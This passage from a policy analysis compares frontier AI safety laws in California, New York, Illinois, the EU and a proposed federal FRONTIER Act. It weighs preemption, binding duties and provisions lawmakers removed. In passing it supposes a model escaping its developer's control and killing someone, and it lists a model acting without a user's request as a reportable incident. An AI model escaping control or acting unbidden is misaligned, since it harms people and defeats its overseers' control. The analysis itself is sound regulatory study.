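The technology trade groups had less reason to be pleased because the sponsors had narrowed preemption and kept outside audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wasn't among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted. Its head, Matt Schruers, said on December 1 that preemption wasn't an objective "for its own sake" and that what mattered was whether the country had a harmonized approach. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers also wanted lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure, perhaps using international standards.

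### The change to a floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption." The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. As of November 29, she hadn't released the full text.

Incident-reporting deadlines would be easy to compare, and a 72-hour federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. Illinois's audit would be harder to compare because it checks more of what a company publishes than the July bill's compliance audit does, but Illinois has no equivalent to the verifiers. The Illinois audit would probably survive if courts compared the laws one duty at a time. If they compared each law as a whole, they might decide that the federal act was more protective and displace the Illinois law entirely. The final text would need to specify which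 comparison applies and who makes it.

The floor addresses much of what ARI, the AFL-CIO and the state legislators objected to. It is also close to what Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for on November 30. It does less for OpenAI and CCIA, which want a single set of rules, because any state could still add its own.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's co-author, Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

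### Prospects in December 2026

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and neither chamber has voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill would therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. The White House has been skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

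Schruers, Butler and Fiefia disagree about preemption, but none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law when they spoke on a panel on December 1. Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Until Congress acts, the state laws stay in force, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

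## Do the endorsements share a binding core?

AI developers and safety advocates agree on some of the substance of transparency policy. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. He thought this part of the debate could move quickly (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

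Liccardo had good grounds for his claim. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 with its annual audit, and advocacy groups that want much stricter rules sponsored SB 53. But supporters of "auditing" may disagree about whether an auditor should just check paperwork or be able to stop a release. Liccardo's claim means more if the supporters have accepted the same duties and those duties limit what a developer may do.

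### Supporting one rule for different reasons

The supporters don't have to agree on why they want disclosure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept a rule or a result without settling the theory behind it. For example, two people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one because they feel a duty to nature and the other because a species might yield a medicine.

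People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Sunstein's examples include people who favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. "AI companies should be transparent" is a principle of this sort. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is a specific rule, more like a speed limit, so people who want disclosure for opposite reasons can still support it and agree on whether a company has met it.

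Agreement of this kind can sustain a working law. Sunstein describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission couldn't agree on how much punishment should reflect what offenders deserve and how much it should aim to deter crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given. California's legislators did something similar when they legally required the frameworks that leading developers already published.

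But people can agree on a bad rule. Sunstein notes that past criminal sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. Companies' existing frameworks may likewise contain weak thresholds.

The agreement also doesn't settle questions that the rule leaves open. According to Sunstein, legislators often agree only that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to decide what that means. SB 53 leaves many such decisions to the company. The law's supporters all agreed that a developer should describe its thresholds, but they didn't agree on how dangerous a model must be to cross one.

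In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy so that people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, could cooperate with people who worry about much more powerful future systems. They warned that the partners may not know which new question will break their agreement, and that a quick deal on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. The worst outcome would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development," which would hide the disagreement without producing any policy. To avoid this, they recommended agreeing on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

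By that standard, the state laws are much better than a general declaration because they specify documents, deadlines and penalties. But they are still vague about what developers must commit to in the most important document, the safety framework.

### Three tests of a binding duty

A duty has to pass three tests to belong to a binding core:

1. **Can an authority enforce it?** An official or a court must be able to impose a consequence when a developer breaks the rule. The promises in the Paris Call fail this test.
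2. **Does it rule out something a developer would otherwise choose to do?** A speed limit of 200 mph is enforceable but wouldn't slow down many drivers.
3. **Does support last when the duty becomes costly?** A household that supported a speed camera might change its mind after its first fine.

The three state laws, the European rules and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act have six duties in common, though the details differ. In Europe, several of these duties come from the code of practice, so a company that hasn't signed it may comply with the AI Act in another way. The federal duties would bind only if Congress passed the bill. The table applies the tests to large developers.

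| Common duty | Enforceable? | What does it rule out? | Has support survived a real cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes | Having no framework | The cost is low, since leading developers already had one |
| Follow the framework | Yes in the states; less directly elsewhere | Breaking a promise, but not rewriting it | Doubtful, since companies have loosened their frameworks |
| Report on a model at release | Yes | Releasing a major model without any report | Not yet tested |
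| Tell an authority about risks from internal use | Yes in the states; only partly in Europe | Very little | Not yet tested |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Hiding the worst incidents | Not yet tested |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | Yes | Lying in an official report | Not yet tested |

All six duties pass the first test in at least some places. The duties to follow a framework, report on a new model, report incidents and avoid false statements also narrowly pass the second. The duty to write a framework mostly fails the second test for companies that already had one. The duty to report on internal use also fails it because, in the states, a company that makes no assessment has nothing to send. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the federal bill would also require large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use.

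The rules overlap less than the table's headings suggest. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, all five sets of rules would normally require a report. But the European code and the federal bill also cover the theft of model weights before anyone is hurt, while California's and New York's laws don't. The state bans on false statements also cover far more than the federal ban would, and the European fines are for misleading the regulator.

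Nobody can yet say that any of the six has passed the third test. California's duties have been in force for less than a year, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. The best evidence so far comes from related cases and is mixed. xAI sued California over the training-data law, which it thought would expose trade secrets. Anthropic, by contrast, now asks for rules that could delay its own models.

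OpenAI may provide the next evidence, because California's lawsuit uses the company's publications against it and so gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to prefer shorter ones. If OpenAI and its competitors keep publishing unfavorable findings and supporting the laws that require them to, the third test will look much easier to pass.

### What legislators removed

Earlier texts contained duties that would have easily passed the second test. California left most of them out of SB 53, and New York removed most of them from the RAISE Act in the March 2026 amendment, after the governor had signed the original. These cuts suggest that support for binding rules did not extend to the duties that were dropped.

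The next table compares two pairs of texts. The details for SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, come from the California Assembly analysis of SB 53. The New York columns compare the version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* legislators passed in June 2025 with the New York State Senate's text of the March 2026 amendment.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
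|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Safeguards | Reasonable efforts to install them | Company describes its own approach and must follow it | "Appropriate" safeguards | Company describes its own approach in detail and must follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
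| Outside compliance audit | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Test results | Company keeps them | Company publishes a summary | Company keeps enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Company publishes a summary |
| Officials' access to unredacted safety documents | On request | No routine access | On request, except for redactions that federal law requires | No routine access |
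| Court orders against violations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important provision that both states dropped was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. For example, if a developer's filter let through 40% of dangerous biology requests, the Attorney General could have asked a court under New York's June 2025 text to stop the release because the filter was too weak. Under the amended text, the developer can release the model as long as it follows its own framework and publishes the required summaries.

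The original New York ban also covered a company's own use of a model, because it defined "deploy" to include such use except for purposes such as developing or testing the model. A company might therefore have broken the law by giving a dangerous model to its own staff for everyday work. The amended definition covers only making a model available to other people.

The list of reportable incidents also shrank. In June 2025 it included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting without a user's request. A developer would have had to report any of these within 72 hours if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have matched this list much more closely than the current one, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack provided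 such evidence.

SB 1047's penalties are harder to compare with SB 53's because they would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. But if the computing power used to train a model cost $200 million, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offense would have been $20 million, or 20 times SB 53's limit.

Although the New York amendment dropped the act's direct limits on dangerous models, it required more disclosure and made some other parts stricter. It added release reports, regular summaries of internal risk, registration, and an office that can write rules. It lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50. The ban on false statements, which had covered only knowing falsehoods and omissions about the required documents, now covers statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

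AI companies' objections may not be the only reason the RAISE Act changed. Governor Hochul justified changing it by writing that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Words such as "unreasonable" and "appropriate" do leave a lot to a judge. But legislators could have defined an unreasonable risk or told an agency to do so, and they removed the ban instead.

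When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards without considering how people would use a model, and he wanted rules based on evidence. His working group later supplied some of that evidence. But he later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and differs from SB 1047 most in what it demands of developers.

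Legislators then weakened SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made reports on internal risk confidential instead of public. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

The main trade groups still opposed the bill after these changes. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Some may not have had time to update their positions after the last changes. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the analysis.

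### The argument that a shared minimum is growing

Supporters of the state laws can reply that the first version of a law doesn't have to contain everything. California enacted a law on publication and incident reports in September 2025. Just over nine months later, Illinois added an annual outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York without success. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill with the audit in it, and no member of the Illinois House voted against it.

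Other legislators have become interested in independent verification organizations. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia's SB 384 directs officials to study whether such organizations are feasible. The FRONTIER Act would use them to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.

The laws also make it harder for companies to abandon good practices. A duty to publish a report at release can prohibit conduct like Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's missing card for Grok 4. Even if the duty only describes what the most careful developer already does, it can bind less careful competitors, or that same developer if its standards slip.

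The case is strongest on consistency. Morrison Foerster describes the framework and release-report duties in California and New York as identical, although New York requires more detail. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models nationwide, including in those states. Levi and colleagues instead see an emerging patchwork. The main duties are similar enough that a developer can build one compliance program, though that program must still handle different deadlines, filings and audits.

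Another reason for optimism is Sunstein's argument that incompletely theorized agreements leave people room to change their minds, because nobody has committed to a complete theory. A legislator who supported audits only to check compliance might read three years of audit reports and decide that compliance isn't enough. That legislator could then support a stricter law without repudiating the earlier vote.

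### The argument that developers endorse what they already do

Skeptics can point to the findings in New York's law, where the legislature acknowledged that the major AI developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. A company that already publishes a framework and a system card gives up little by endorsing a law that requires both. In return, it gets credit for supporting regulation, and its less careful competitors have to publish the same documents.

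The endorsements fit this explanation, even for audits. In Stelling and colleagues' study of 2025 frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI scored far higher for their commitments to external audit than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported making audits mandatory, while the other three don't seem to have endorsed a law that requires them.

The removed provisions strengthen the skeptics' case. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would matter most when a developer wanted to release one. Requiring the developer to describe its approach matters less, because it can write a framework that permits the release. An audit helps less than it seems to, because the developer can promise less or keep its most ambitious commitments in voluntary documents that the auditor may never have to check.

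OpenAI's support for a federal law that displaces state rules raises a further doubt about its endorsement of the Illinois audit. The endorsement hasn't yet cost the company much, because it came about a year and a half before the first audit could begin, and a later federal law might remove the requirement before it took effect. That doesn't prove OpenAI was insincere, since it has long asked for uniform national rules.

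Still, the laws do require something new. According to the same New York finding, not all developers disclose enough, or do so consistently. Some industry groups considered even the paperwork burdensome. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance Association called parts of the June 2025 bill "busy work." The association also argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use, and that companies might withhold advanced models from New York. These groups would have had little reason to fight so hard if they had expected no change in their members' behavior.

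Both arguments are partly right because they concern different kinds of constraint. Support is much broader for requiring developers to keep their promises than for letting others decide what those promises must be. The shared minimum has grown mainly by making promises easier for outsiders to check, and the state laws have done much less to make them more demanding. Europe's limits on unacceptable systemic risk do more, as would the FRONTIER Act's verifiers and power to suspend a model. But Meta refused to sign the European code, and the federal bill hasn't passed.

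### Do the same duties recur in other countries?

If the common duties reflect wide agreement about frontier AI, they should also appear in countries without a major developer to protect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It covers the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. By its estimates, none was home to a company that had trained a model above California's computing threshold.

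The researchers looked for official laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by July 30, 2026. They sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence. They had no separate category for published frameworks or release reports, so the study can't show how often those two duties recur, but it is more useful for incident reporting and outside checks.

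Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven cover all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have provisions in every area but no binding law in any of them, and Kenya's most demanding duties are in a bill that legislators hadn't passed. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions agree on the form of regulation but not on its legal force.

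Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on risk assessment, but only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have any in binding law. Brazil's and Australia's binding provisions apply to bodies such as courts and suppliers of internet services, not to model developers. Fewer than a quarter of all the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires a model developer to undergo or carry out an evaluation.

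Even the European duties are not fully uniform. Schwab and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, so the code's detailed rules for developers bind only the companies that sign it. They also cite Gomez and colleagues' finding that California's categories of harm have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. Requirements that share the name "incident reporting" may therefore cover different incidents.

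These numbers have limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and they based parts of their method on the EU's AI Act, which makes Europe's coverage look more complete. They counted provisions without measuring how strong each one was or whether officials enforced it. They also left out voluntary industry commitments and duties to report near misses. Weak law is not always evidence of weak support, because a government with no frontier developer may want a binding duty but doubt that it could enforce one against an American company.

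Strict rules in one place might still affect people elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that AI companies can confine many disclosure duties to one market. A developer could give European customers a full risk assessment and Kenyan customers a short notice while selling both the same model. Iradukunda argues that the European code will spread further, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market would be expensive. Customers in Kenya might get a safer model if a developer trained it to be less capable of helping with biological weapons, but they might not benefit if the developer only wrote a better report for European officials.
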